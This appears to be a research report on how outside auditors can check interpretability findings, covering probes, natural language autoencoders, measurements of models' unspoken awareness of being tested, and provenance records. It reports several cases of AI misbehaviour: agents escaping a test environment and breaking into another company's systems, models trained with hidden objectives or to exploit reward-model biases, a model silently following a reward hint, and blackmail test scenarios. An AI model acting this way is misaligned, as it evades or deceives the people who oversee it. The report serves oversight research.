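# Making interpretability findings auditable by third parties who lack the model weights

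## Interpretability findings and what an outsider can see

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Companies that build large language models have begun to base safety claims on it. For example, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 showed internal signs of recognising a test more often than it said so. In this report, a "finding" is a claim about what happens inside a model.

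The developer who reports a finding has the model's weights and can repeat the measurement. An outside auditor usually cannot, because the weights are a trade secret and a leak could let someone misuse a dangerous model. The auditor therefore works from what the developer provides, which is a written claim and perhaps some stored data or a way to send the model questions. How much the auditor can check depends on what the model computes, which parts of the computation the developer saves, and what access the auditor gets.

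### Inside a language model

To run a language model, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, often several dozen, and each layer does arithmetic on them using the model's weights. The weights are numbers set during training, billions of them in a large model, and they stay the same for every prompt. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the software to run them has the model. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

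An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token, and it changes with the text. In most current models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the list it receives. This running sum is called the residual stream, and interpretability researchers often take their measurements there. Other people can find the same activation only if they are told the model, the text, the layer and the token.

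People can't interpret activations by looking at the raw numbers, so researchers use a reader, which is any tool that turns activations into a score, a label or a piece of text.

The simplest tool for reading activations is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations at one layer from texts with known labels, such as honest and dishonest replies, and fits a list of coefficients *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w · h + b* is high for one group of activations *h* and low for the other. If the probe then scores new activations correctly, this shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it.

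A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. Researchers train it to rebuild each activation as a sum of learned directions, or features, drawn from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. Someone must then work out what each feature represents, typically from the texts that activate it most. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this step can be difficult and that the dictionary can have unpredicted gaps.

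In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two texts, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the activation at that place has a causal effect on the output, which a probe score alone cannot establish.

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer describes an activation in ordinary words, and the reconstructor produces an activation from that description alone. Training adjusts both parts to bring the reconstructed activation closer to the original.

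### Levels of access

The terms for an auditor's level of access come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapted them to AI and added two categories, de facto white-box and outside-the-box access. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

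| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to the auditor's own prompts | Run test sets, search for inputs that produce harmful replies |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or activations | All of the above, plus attacks guided by the probabilities |
| De facto white-box | The right to run any process on the model through an interface, without copying the weights | Attacks that use gradients, interpretability work, further training of the model |
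| White-box | The weights | All of the above, on the auditor's own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, methods, internal test results | Examine how the developer built and tested the model, and plan better tests |

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access alone. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this, since the explanations language models give tend not to match the computation behind the answer.

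Their example is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor who sees only the model's replies may find no pandering to conservatives or liberals in a large sample, but the next reply could still pander. If every classifier tried on the model's activations failed to tell whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. It would not be proof, since a better classifier might succeed, but it would be evidence about inputs nobody has tried.

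Developers object that deeper access increases the risk of leaks. To limit that risk, Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and the confidentiality rules that financial auditors already work under. Later proposals add sealed hardware. But Casper and colleagues also warn that some internal quantities, such as the products of weights and activations, may still let an outsider reconstruct the weights. A developer may therefore hesitate to share raw internal data for security reasons rather than to avoid embarrassment.

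Grey-box access can by definition include activations, yet Casper and colleagues list interpretability as possible only from de facto white-box access upwards. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, count sparse autoencoders and several other techniques as feasible for an evaluator who sees only particular layers. Much of the difference depends on whether a technique reads activations or writes them. A probe or a sparse autoencoder only reads them, so an auditor with a file of stored activations and a copy of the probe or autoencoder can rerun it and check the output. Patching writes a changed activation back into the model and needs the model running, so an auditor with only stored data has to take any causal experiment on trust or ask the developer to repeat it.

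Few outside auditors can see a model's activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) described the best access that outside evaluators had under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers had at various times let evaluators fine-tune a model on their own data, adjust some sampling parameters, and view the log-probabilities of output tokens, but none of these reveals activations. No leading company appeared to have given evaluators more than the minimum of 20 business days.

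Outside access can be even more restricted after an accident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the investigation in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They see a choice emerging between a few embedded assessors with wide access and many independent auditors with little.

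### How much access is enough

After 2024, the argument was roughly that more access is better, and it had some experimental support. In one auditing game, researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team limited to queries did not. But Anthropic has since said that its earlier interpretability tools helped in this game by leading the auditor back to the incriminating training data. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the game does not show how much access to the internals helps by itself.

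Goyal and colleagues tried to quantify that by measuring performance on three audit tasks while separately varying three resources: how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts the auditor had, and how large a probe the auditor could train. The probes were small nonlinear neural networks.

Lie detection is the task closest to a safety finding. The team used four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters and transcripts in which a system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe had to separate lies from honest replies. It was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

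| What the auditor has | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no activations | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, activations from one layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, activations from one layer | 0.98 |

The layer nearest the output accounted for nearly all of the gain from access. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though results for Mistral, the smallest of the four models, kept improving as the probe used more layers. A developer could therefore give an auditor without the weights most of what this kind of check needs by releasing activations from a single layer on a modest number of transcripts.

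With the most data and full access, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. In one setting, where the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the probes for two models did no better than chance. More training data tended to make performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie, which may be absent when a model lies for some other reason.

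In one of their other two tasks, estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, the level of access hardly mattered, because the outputs already contain the answer and the auditor mostly needs more of them. Access was decisive in the other task, catching a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. With only the final prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data it had. Its score rose by 0.08 when it was also given the raw output score, by 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by another 0.05 with the first. The authors' explanation is that a developer can easily flip one output but would find it harder to fake several layers of activations that fit together. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to authenticate recorded activations, but the evidence comes from toy classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers.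 The authors add that an auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to notice the faking.

Readers therefore learn little from a bare statement that an auditor "had access." *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for evaluation reports that includes the level and type of access. Goyal and colleagues think rules should specify data and computing power as well as access.

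### How many public claims can outsiders check?

Most readers of a safety claim have only the document to go on. In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public artifacts by 12 model creators on a six-field rubric for reproducibility, using only the information released alongside each claim. About thirteen of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable.

The three main failures were ambiguous wording, incompletely specified protocols, and missing access to the context of the evaluation. Only the third involves secrecy. A developer can clarify the wording and specify the protocol fully without sharing the model weights, which suggests that a fair part of the problem is easy to fix.

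The study is a proof of concept with a custom rubric, so its exact percentage may not be reliable. A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, used a three-point scale to grade 412 claims from 68 model cards (the fact sheets that accompany a model) and 24 reports from the benchmark project HELM. It rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported. Safety claims did worst, at 26.3%. The two studies apply different standards, "directly verifiable" and "well supported", but in both of them most claims fall short.

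Neither study examines interpretability findings separately, and there is reason to expect these to do worse. Outsiders can often check a benchmark score by rerunning the benchmark through the public interface, but they can't check a closed model's activations this way.

*Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) compares 21 governance instruments with the access they give to verifiers. Even on a lenient reading, 17 of them call for at least one category of claim that an independent verifier could not confirm with that access. The hardest claims to verify are high-stakes claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Queries alone cannot settle these, for the reason Casper and colleagues gave, so developers are likely to turn to evidence from inside the model.

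### Four questions for the auditor

Suppose a developer says that a deception probe stayed below its alarm threshold on 98% of test conversations, and supplies the stored activations and scores. An auditor without the weights would need to establish four things.

An outsider can't tell by looking at a file of activations which model produced it. The activations might come from an earlier checkpoint, a smaller model in the same family, or a version without the last round of training.

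Someone could have altered the record by editing the scores after the fact, or by leaving the scores alone and dropping the conversations that came out badly, which is harder to spot.

**Was the computation done as stated?** The developer names a layer, a probe and a threshold. The auditor needs to know that applying these settings to the same activations gives the reported scores. A file and a copy of the reader help most with this question.

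**Does the claim follow from the data?** An auditor with perfect answers to the other three questions can still be misled on this one. If the probe was trained on instructed lies but the claim is about lies in general, the results of Goyal and colleagues give good grounds to doubt the claim, even if the file is authentic. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), separates what is claimed, what was tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Cryptography can't help with any of these, and it may even do some harm. Paris, Moon and Guo argue in *Don't Trust the Process* (2026) that technical verification can create unwarranted trust in the system behind it.

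## Stating a finding so that it can be checked

An auditor can check a record against a claim only if the developer has defined the claim's terms. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with this 2026 model, shows how the result varies with the definitions. According to its key findings, the model "privately considers the possibility that it's being tested" in about 29% of test transcripts. For the same tests, the detailed section reports awareness of being tested in 7.6% of the model's turns, unspoken awareness in about 29% of conversation branches, and at least some awareness in most full investigations.

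A branch is one conversation as the model sees it, and an investigation can contain many branches. Longer units are more likely to include a flagged turn, so they give higher percentages. All three figures can be right, but an outsider who has only the summary sentence can't tell which to recompute, because "transcript" could mean a branch or an investigation.

### Five kinds of claim

Some claims about a model's internals are stronger than others, and evidence that is ample for one kind of claim can be useless for another. The examples below all concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

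| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observation on one input | At this token, the reader's output mentions a safety test | The text, token position, layer, activation and reader output |
| Rate over a population | The reader flags 16% of transcripts from a coding test | The sampling method, sample size, unit of counting, flagging rule and its error rate |
| Correlation with behaviour | The model refuses more often in flagged transcripts | Reader scores and behaviour labels for all transcripts, flagged or not |
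| Cause | Suppressing this direction makes the model comply more often | An experiment that changes the activations, with control changes of similar size |
| Absence | The model does not suspect a test in this setting | A sample large enough to catch rare cases, and a known detection rate for the reader |

Claims most often go beyond their evidence when they move from correlation to cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which ranks questions by the evidence they need. A probe score provides evidence only for the bottom rung, association. Patching provides evidence for the middle rung, the effect of a change, but only for the prompts tested. The top rung concerns single cases, such as whether the model would have refused a request in a particular past conversation if its activations had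 been different. Answering that requires specifying what else stays fixed.

A correlation can also involve a property other than the one claimed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model tested, while more than 93.9% of the models' responses did not express awareness of being tested. The probes could have detected some other difference between the two sets, such as their formatting, rather than silent recognition of a test, because the labels record only where each prompt came from. The result also does not link the activations to behaviour. When Anthropic looked for such a link in Mythos Preview, it saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that evoked the most unspoken awareness and the rest.

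Researchers can test a causal claim by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Anthropic subtracted directions related to testing and monitoring from an early version of Mythos Preview, and used random directions as a control. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately in Anthropic's automated audits, mostly as cooperation with misuse. This supports a claim about the effect of those directions, at that strength, in those audits, but doesn't establish that the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested. The blogger thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6* covers a similar result for Opus 4.6 and the alternative reading that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal.

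Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure is uncertain, because seven language models that scored the same claims with the same codebook gave estimates from 34% to 66%. The codebook also places the verb "encodes" on the top rung of the ladder, while the paper's checklist for authors places it on the bottom one. A developer can avoid the problem by naming the measurement instead of relying on a verb.

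### Why absence is hardest to support

Queries alone can't settle a claim that something is absent from a model. Looking inside the model helps, but when a reader finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or the reader missed it.

Suppose a share *p* of transcripts contain unspoken awareness, and the reader flags a fraction *s* of these and no others. It then flags a share *s · p* of all transcripts. If an auditor sees no flags in *n* randomly chosen transcripts, *s · p* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 transcripts. In that case *p* is also below 1% if the reader flags every case, but could be as high as 5% if it flags only one in five. If *s* is unknown, the result puts no useful limit on *p*.

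To measure *s*, researchers need cases in which they know the model was aware, and these are hard to find. The model's spontaneous statements are a poor guide. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Someone who saw only the figures for spontaneous mentions might have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

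Donnelly and colleagues therefore created a label by training Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then checked whether activation readers built without knowledge of the sign could predict it from activations recorded before it appeared. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is chance.

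| Reader | Best median score over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into likely words | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.632 |

On one of the four benchmarks, none of these three readers did clearly better than chance. Some of the misses may have occurred because the model had not yet recognised the test at the point where the readers were applied. The sign is also an imperfect label, since it closely tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam question and mostly failed to appear on safety tests, even where the original model had often voiced suspicion. Still, an auditor should not take a negative result from any of these readers as evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. The study did not include natural language autoencoders, so it gives no detection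 rate for the tool that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6.

Developers can report that they did not find something instead of claiming that it is absent. Anthropic, for example, writes that it does "not find significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals" in Mythos Preview. An auditor can examine this more modest claim if the developer lists where it looked and what it could have detected, but could not examine the claim that the model has no misaligned goals in the same way.

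### How Anthropic measured unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6

In Anthropic's public summary of its work on natural language autoencoders, the finding is that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview "believed they were being tested more often than they let on". The measurement behind this is a rate over a population. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained it for Opus 4.6 as follows:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript. The tokens could come from any turn, but not from tool calls.
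2. For each token, the verbalizer wrote an explanation of the activation at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
3. A grader, which is another language model with a fixed prompt, judged whether each explanation showed evaluation awareness.
4. They counted the transcript as aware if the grader said yes to any of the 50 explanations.
5. A separate grader read the transcript itself for spoken awareness.

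The researchers found the first grader difficult to design because it had to distinguish explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% (all but five or six). This is good evidence that the grader classifies explanations as its designers would, but it is not evidence about whether the explanations are true of the model.

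The paper's examples show how fine the distinction is. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, an explanation that mentioned a "GPQA-style question" counted as aware, but one that mentioned an "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. A transcript can therefore count as aware because an explanation named a benchmark, which is weaker than a belief that someone is running a test.

The team applied the procedure to seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations and, for comparison, real use, including internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It flagged 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The team treated this rate as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output contained no mention of being tested. The public summary reports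 rates of 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary use of claude.ai.

Fifty transcripts are a small sample for setting a noise floor. Two flags in 50 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 0.5% to 14%. The 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified is well above that range, but a 6% rate on an evaluation is not clearly different from the rate in ordinary coding sessions.

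Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare evaluations or conditions with one another. They warn that a score of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is in an evaluation 20% of the time, and they call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the procedure found less awareness than the model expressed aloud, apparently because 50 tokens out of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage.

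### Rewriting "the model knew it was being tested"

Nobody could audit that sentence. It has no population and no comparison, and no result would count against it. A developer with Anthropic's data could instead claim that Claude Opus 4.6 shows unspoken evaluation awareness more often in the destructive-coding test than in ordinary coding work, by at least five percentage points, and define the terms like this:

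| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Population | Transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 on the destructive-coding evaluation, 200 drawn at random |
| Comparison group | Internal Claude Code transcripts, 200 drawn at random |
| Layer | The one on which Anthropic trained the autoencoder, about two-thirds of the way through the model |
| Reader | The natural language autoencoder for Opus 4.6, plus the grader with its published prompt |
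| Threshold | At least 1 of 50 explanations graded as aware, and no spoken awareness in the transcript |
| Refuting result | A gap of less than five percentage points in a fresh draw of the same size |

The sample size and the five-point margin are illustrative, but the developer has to set both before drawing the transcripts. A sample of this size would wrongly refute the claim less than one time in a hundred if the true rates are 16% and 4%, and would wrongly support it about as rarely if both are 4%. Samples of 50 would be too small, because a gap at least as wide as eight flags against two, in either direction, would occur by chance about nine times in a hundred.

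The new claim drops the word "knew" and is about how often a defined procedure gives a certain result. An outsider can check that without settling what the model believes. Whether the result reveals a belief depends on how far the explanations can be trusted, and the developer has to argue for that separately. The developer would also need a steering experiment to claim that suspicion improved the model's behaviour.

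Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors includes a line for alternative explanations that the evidence does not rule out. For this claim, an obvious alternative is that the reader may be responding to danger, because the destructive-coding test puts the model in a risky situation, while most Claude Code sessions are routine. Anthropic raises a similar doubt about its Mythos Preview controls. It flagged only 7 of about 2,700 turns there, but notes that false alarms could be more common in real work with higher stakes. A comparison group of risky but genuine coding sessions would help separate the two explanations.

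### What a general standard leaves open

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes requiring this kind of discipline of the whole field. It argues that interpretability could be used to evaluate models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism on every run and the interpretation also holds for unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if it states in advance what the model will do under new conditions.

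A translation model that has to choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish shows why a finding needs to include a prediction. Suppose a neuron pushes the model towards the masculine form, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Both interpretations fit the data, and telling them apart requires a case where they differ, such as a female doctor. Evaluation awareness has the same problem. Every GPQA question is a test item and also looks like one, so a reader that detects exam formatting would give the same results as a reader that detects the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The two interpretations predict different results when a real student pastes in a homework problem.

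Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three criteria, and none meets them all. Linear probes do best, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. Five of the twelve ratings are "maybe". Lee and colleagues do not rate natural language autoencoders.

The proposal's main gap for an auditor is its lack of numbers. It does not specify how large an effect must be, how many repeat runs are enough or how closely they must agree. It also does not specify what a developer should save so that others can repeat the runs. For predictions from the geometry of activations, the paper lists several quantities that a researcher could commit to but does not choose one.

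*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives more specific guidance on a narrower subject, the scores that researchers give to machine-written explanations of a model's features. It recommends repeating the evaluation several times while varying one factor, by default the random draw of examples. The researcher then computes the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between features rather than from the repetition. A value below 0.50 means the scores are too unreliable to interpret. Checking that the explanations look alike from run to run is not enough, because their wording can stay similar while the scores change. The paper's minimum reporting checklist includes the name and version of the model that wrote the explanations.

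Anthropic could run a similar check on Opus 4.6 by repeating the procedure on the same transcripts with newly drawn tokens and new explanations. If the 16 evaluations kept roughly the same order each time, the measure would be steady enough for the comparisons that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend.

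## What the record of an observation must contain

To repeat the Opus 4.6 measurement, a researcher would need to know the procedure, which snapshot of the model the team ran, which layer it read and how it scaled the activations. The explanations depend on all of these details, and nobody can work them out from the published percentages, so the developer has to record them when it makes the measurement.

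### A vocabulary for provenance

Provenance is the documented history of a piece of data. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard *PROV-DM* (2013), a general vocabulary for describing provenance, divides this history into three types of element. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a prompt or a set of weights. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened.

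Named relations connect the elements. The most important are `used`, from an activity to its input, and `wasGeneratedBy`, from an output to the activity that produced it. Others link an output to an earlier entity (`wasDerivedFrom`), an activity to the agent responsible (`wasAssociatedWith`), and an agent to whoever delegated the work (`actedOnBehalfOf`). In these terms, the measurement of unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 is a chain of seven activities:

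| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated |
|---|---|---|
| Run the evaluation | Model checkpoint, system prompt, task prompt | Transcript |
| Draw positions | Transcript, sampling rule | List of 50 token positions |
| Capture activations | Model checkpoint, transcript, positions, choice of layer | 50 activations |
| Verbalize | Activations, scaling factor, verbalizer and its prompt | 50 explanations |
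| Grade the explanations | Explanations, grader model and its prompt | 50 yes-or-no grades |
| Grade the transcript | Transcript, second grader and its prompt | Label for spoken awareness |
| Count | Grades and labels from all transcripts, counting rule | Reported rate |

W3C also provides a text notation, in which the capture step looks like this:

```
used(capture, checkpoint)
used(capture, transcript)
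wasGeneratedBy(activations, capture)
wasAssociatedWith(capture, team, procedure)
```

The last item, `procedure`, is a plan that lists the steps the team intended to follow. Because the plan is a separate entity, an auditor can compare it with what the team did.

PROV suits confidential work fairly well. One of W3C's examples is a record that the consortium could keep for auditors, which cites both public and restricted documents by identifier only. A developer could cite its weights or a secret system prompt in the same way. PROV also treats a set of provenance statements, called a bundle, as an entity, so the record can have its own author and date.

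But a developer can comply fully with PROV and still tell an auditor almost nothing. A statement that someone generated a file can omit the activity that produced it, as long as it includes something else, such as a time. W3C designed the vocabulary for any subject and left the specifics to each discipline, so it doesn't require details such as a layer number. Interpretability researchers have to write their own list of required fields.

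### The fields, and what goes wrong without them

The name "Claude Opus 4.6" covers many sets of weights. Early training checkpoints sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or Spanish, and a finding about that habit may not hold for the released model. The record therefore has to identify the exact checkpoint observed and the checkpoint from which the developer built the reader, which may differ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start their autoencoders for frontier models from early post-training snapshots. They see good transfer to other versions of the same model, but have not studied this carefully.

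The recorded input must include the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before the user's message. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. With no system prompt, it always gave one. When the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Someone who saw only the request and the reply might conclude that the model could not tell odd from even. The record must also contain the system prompt's full text rather than a summary such as "the system prompt mentions a reward", because changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often the model gave even numbers.

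The record should list the token IDs, the numbers that the model receives as input, because storing only the text can also lose information. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and chat software adds control tokens that users never see. When AI agents used a natural language autoencoder to investigate a model with a hidden objective, the revealing explanations appeared most often at one of these control tokens, the one that opens the assistant's reply.

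An auditor can use the token IDs to locate each activation by its position. The record should also include the rule for choosing positions, since a poor choice can miss what the developer is looking for. On the blackmail test, even explanations for tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion did not mention that suspicion.

The choice of layer can determine whether a reader finds the important fact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. It had learned about 52 of these biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, from invented documents describing an Oxford study. The team trained an autoencoder at a layer just before the model's midpoint and applied it to nine prompts. Its explanations mentioned reward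 models and sometimes named the Oxford study. Explanations from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but did not include the terms related to reward models. An auditor who had only the later layer's explanations would have seen the biases but not the objective that explained them.

This evidence comes from one model with an artificial objective, and the team measured success by searching the explanations for matching words. Still, the Opus 4.6 measurement also used a layer two-thirds of the way through, so an auditor should be cautious about its negative results. The record's layer field also needs to be precise, because "Layer 40" is ambiguous unless the developer specifies whether counting starts at zero or one and whether the activation comes from before or after that layer's update.

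Normalisation is easy to leave out of the record. Before the verbalizer receives an activation *h*, the software divides it by its length and multiplies it by a constant α, so the input is *α · h/‖h‖*. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest setting α near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer, and they report that the verbalizer is sensitive to the choice. An auditor who has the correct activations but uses a different α could get different explanations and wrongly suspect tampering. Scaling also discards each activation's original length, which can't be recovered from the scaled file and which a linear probe trained on unscaled activations would need. It is safer to store the unscaled activations with the scaling rule, and to declare any lossy compression separately.

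A reader changes as it trains, so its name alone doesn't identify it. In the Haiku test, mentions of reward-model terms generally rose during training, with a spike about halfway through that the team could not explain. Two snapshots of the same autoencoder could lead an auditor to different conclusions.

The reader's training data matters too. In earlier work on the same Haiku model, auditing agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, and failed with one trained without them. The natural language autoencoders for Claude models trained on about 95% pretraining-like text, and the rest was transcripts of previous Claude models. Before that, they learned to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the team had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge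 that this step introduces unknown biases. With these details, an auditor can at least ask whether a recurring phrase comes from the activation or from the style of the summaries.

The record needs the grader's full prompt and the date when the developer stopped editing it, because changing the wording can change the grades. In a separate task, grading the reports of auditing agents, the team found that an existing grader gave too little credit to evidence from model internals. They added a clause to its instructions, tuned the clause until the grades matched their own judgement of 22 reports, and then froze it.

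Exclusions limit what a rate applies to. The Opus 4.6 procedure skips tokens in tool calls, and the random sample of ordinary user traffic came only from users who had opted in to training. Both choices are reasonable, but the results may not hold for tool calls or for users who opted out. The developer should also list every transcript it dropped and give the reason. If a developer finds 32 flagged transcripts among 400 and drops 200 unflagged ones, the rate rises from 8% to 16%.

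The remaining fields cover software, time and operator. The odd-number result did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API, and the model's answers changed with small numerical differences in the computation. Without the sampling and hardware settings, an auditor could not tell whether a claim was false or held only under certain settings. Timestamps let the auditor check that the developer froze the grader before grading began. The operator field identifies someone who can answer questions. If software did the work, the field should also identify the people it acted for.

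### Tools and formats that could carry the record

In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) break down the vague requirement that people be able to interpret a model into concrete ones, such as saving the training data and the preprocessing steps. They count the original requirement as met if the developer has saved everything the concrete ones call for.

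They tried this on two small models. The first was a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Using only the saved provenance, they removed the empty data points, standardised the input variable and fitted the line in Microsoft Excel, and got the same function as the original code. The second model classified people as having high or low income. They could not reproduce its behaviour from the record, but they saved examples of input changes that would flip the prediction, and used these to map which inputs led to which result.

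Neither experiment involved a language model, and although a complete record lets an auditor check an interpretation, the interpretation may still be wrong. Vonderhaar and colleagues' experience with software is more useful here. They report that common tracking tools such as MLflow and Weights & Biases can record versions of datasets and models but were not designed to record preprocessing steps. They therefore used yProv4ML, a Python library that writes PROV records, but still had to file the preprocessing steps under model parameters, which they call incorrect. Scaling activations is a preprocessing step, so a developer who relies on standard tools could easily lose the record of it or file it where no auditor would look.

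Three other formats come from research data management and software security. RO-Crate packages a folder of files with a machine-readable description of their contents, authors and history. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement about files, which it identifies by their hashes (short fingerprints computed from the contents). A signed model manifest is a list of the hashes of every file in a model, signed by the publisher.

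| Format | What it carries well | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| yProv4ML | Datasets, parameters, software version, times | A proper place for preprocessing steps such as normalisation |
| RO-Crate | Files, authors, software, links between steps | Standard fields for layer, position, normalisation and grader; a built-in signature |
| in-toto attestation | Inputs and outputs of a step, and who signed for them | Fields for capturing and reading activations, until someone defines a statement type for them |
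| Signed model manifest | Identity of the model checkpoint or the reader | Everything about the observation, from the tokens to the grades |

A developer could combine the formats by putting the files in an RO-Crate, describing the chain of activities in PROV, attaching an attestation to each step, and identifying the model and the reader by their manifests. But there is no agreed set of names for the interpretability fields, so two developers could use the same formats and still produce records that software cannot compare.

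### What happened when biologists set a minimum standard

Biologists had a similar problem with microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. The measurements had no natural units, and laboratories processed the scanned images in different ways before they reported a number. In 2001, a group of researchers proposed a standard called Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME). Its six most critical elements, as the FGED Society lists them, have fairly close counterparts in interpretability:

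| MIAME element | Counterpart in an interpretability record |
|---|---|
| Raw data for each chip | Unscaled activations |
| Final processed data | Explanations and grades |
| Description of the samples | Token IDs and source of each transcript |
| Experimental design | Population, random draw and comparison group |
| Description of the chip | Checkpoint, layer and reader |
| Laboratory and processing protocols | Normalisation, prompts, settings and exclusions |

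MIAME also allowed a chip manufacturer to keep the exact DNA sequences on its chip a trade secret if it disclosed the reference sequences from which it had derived them.

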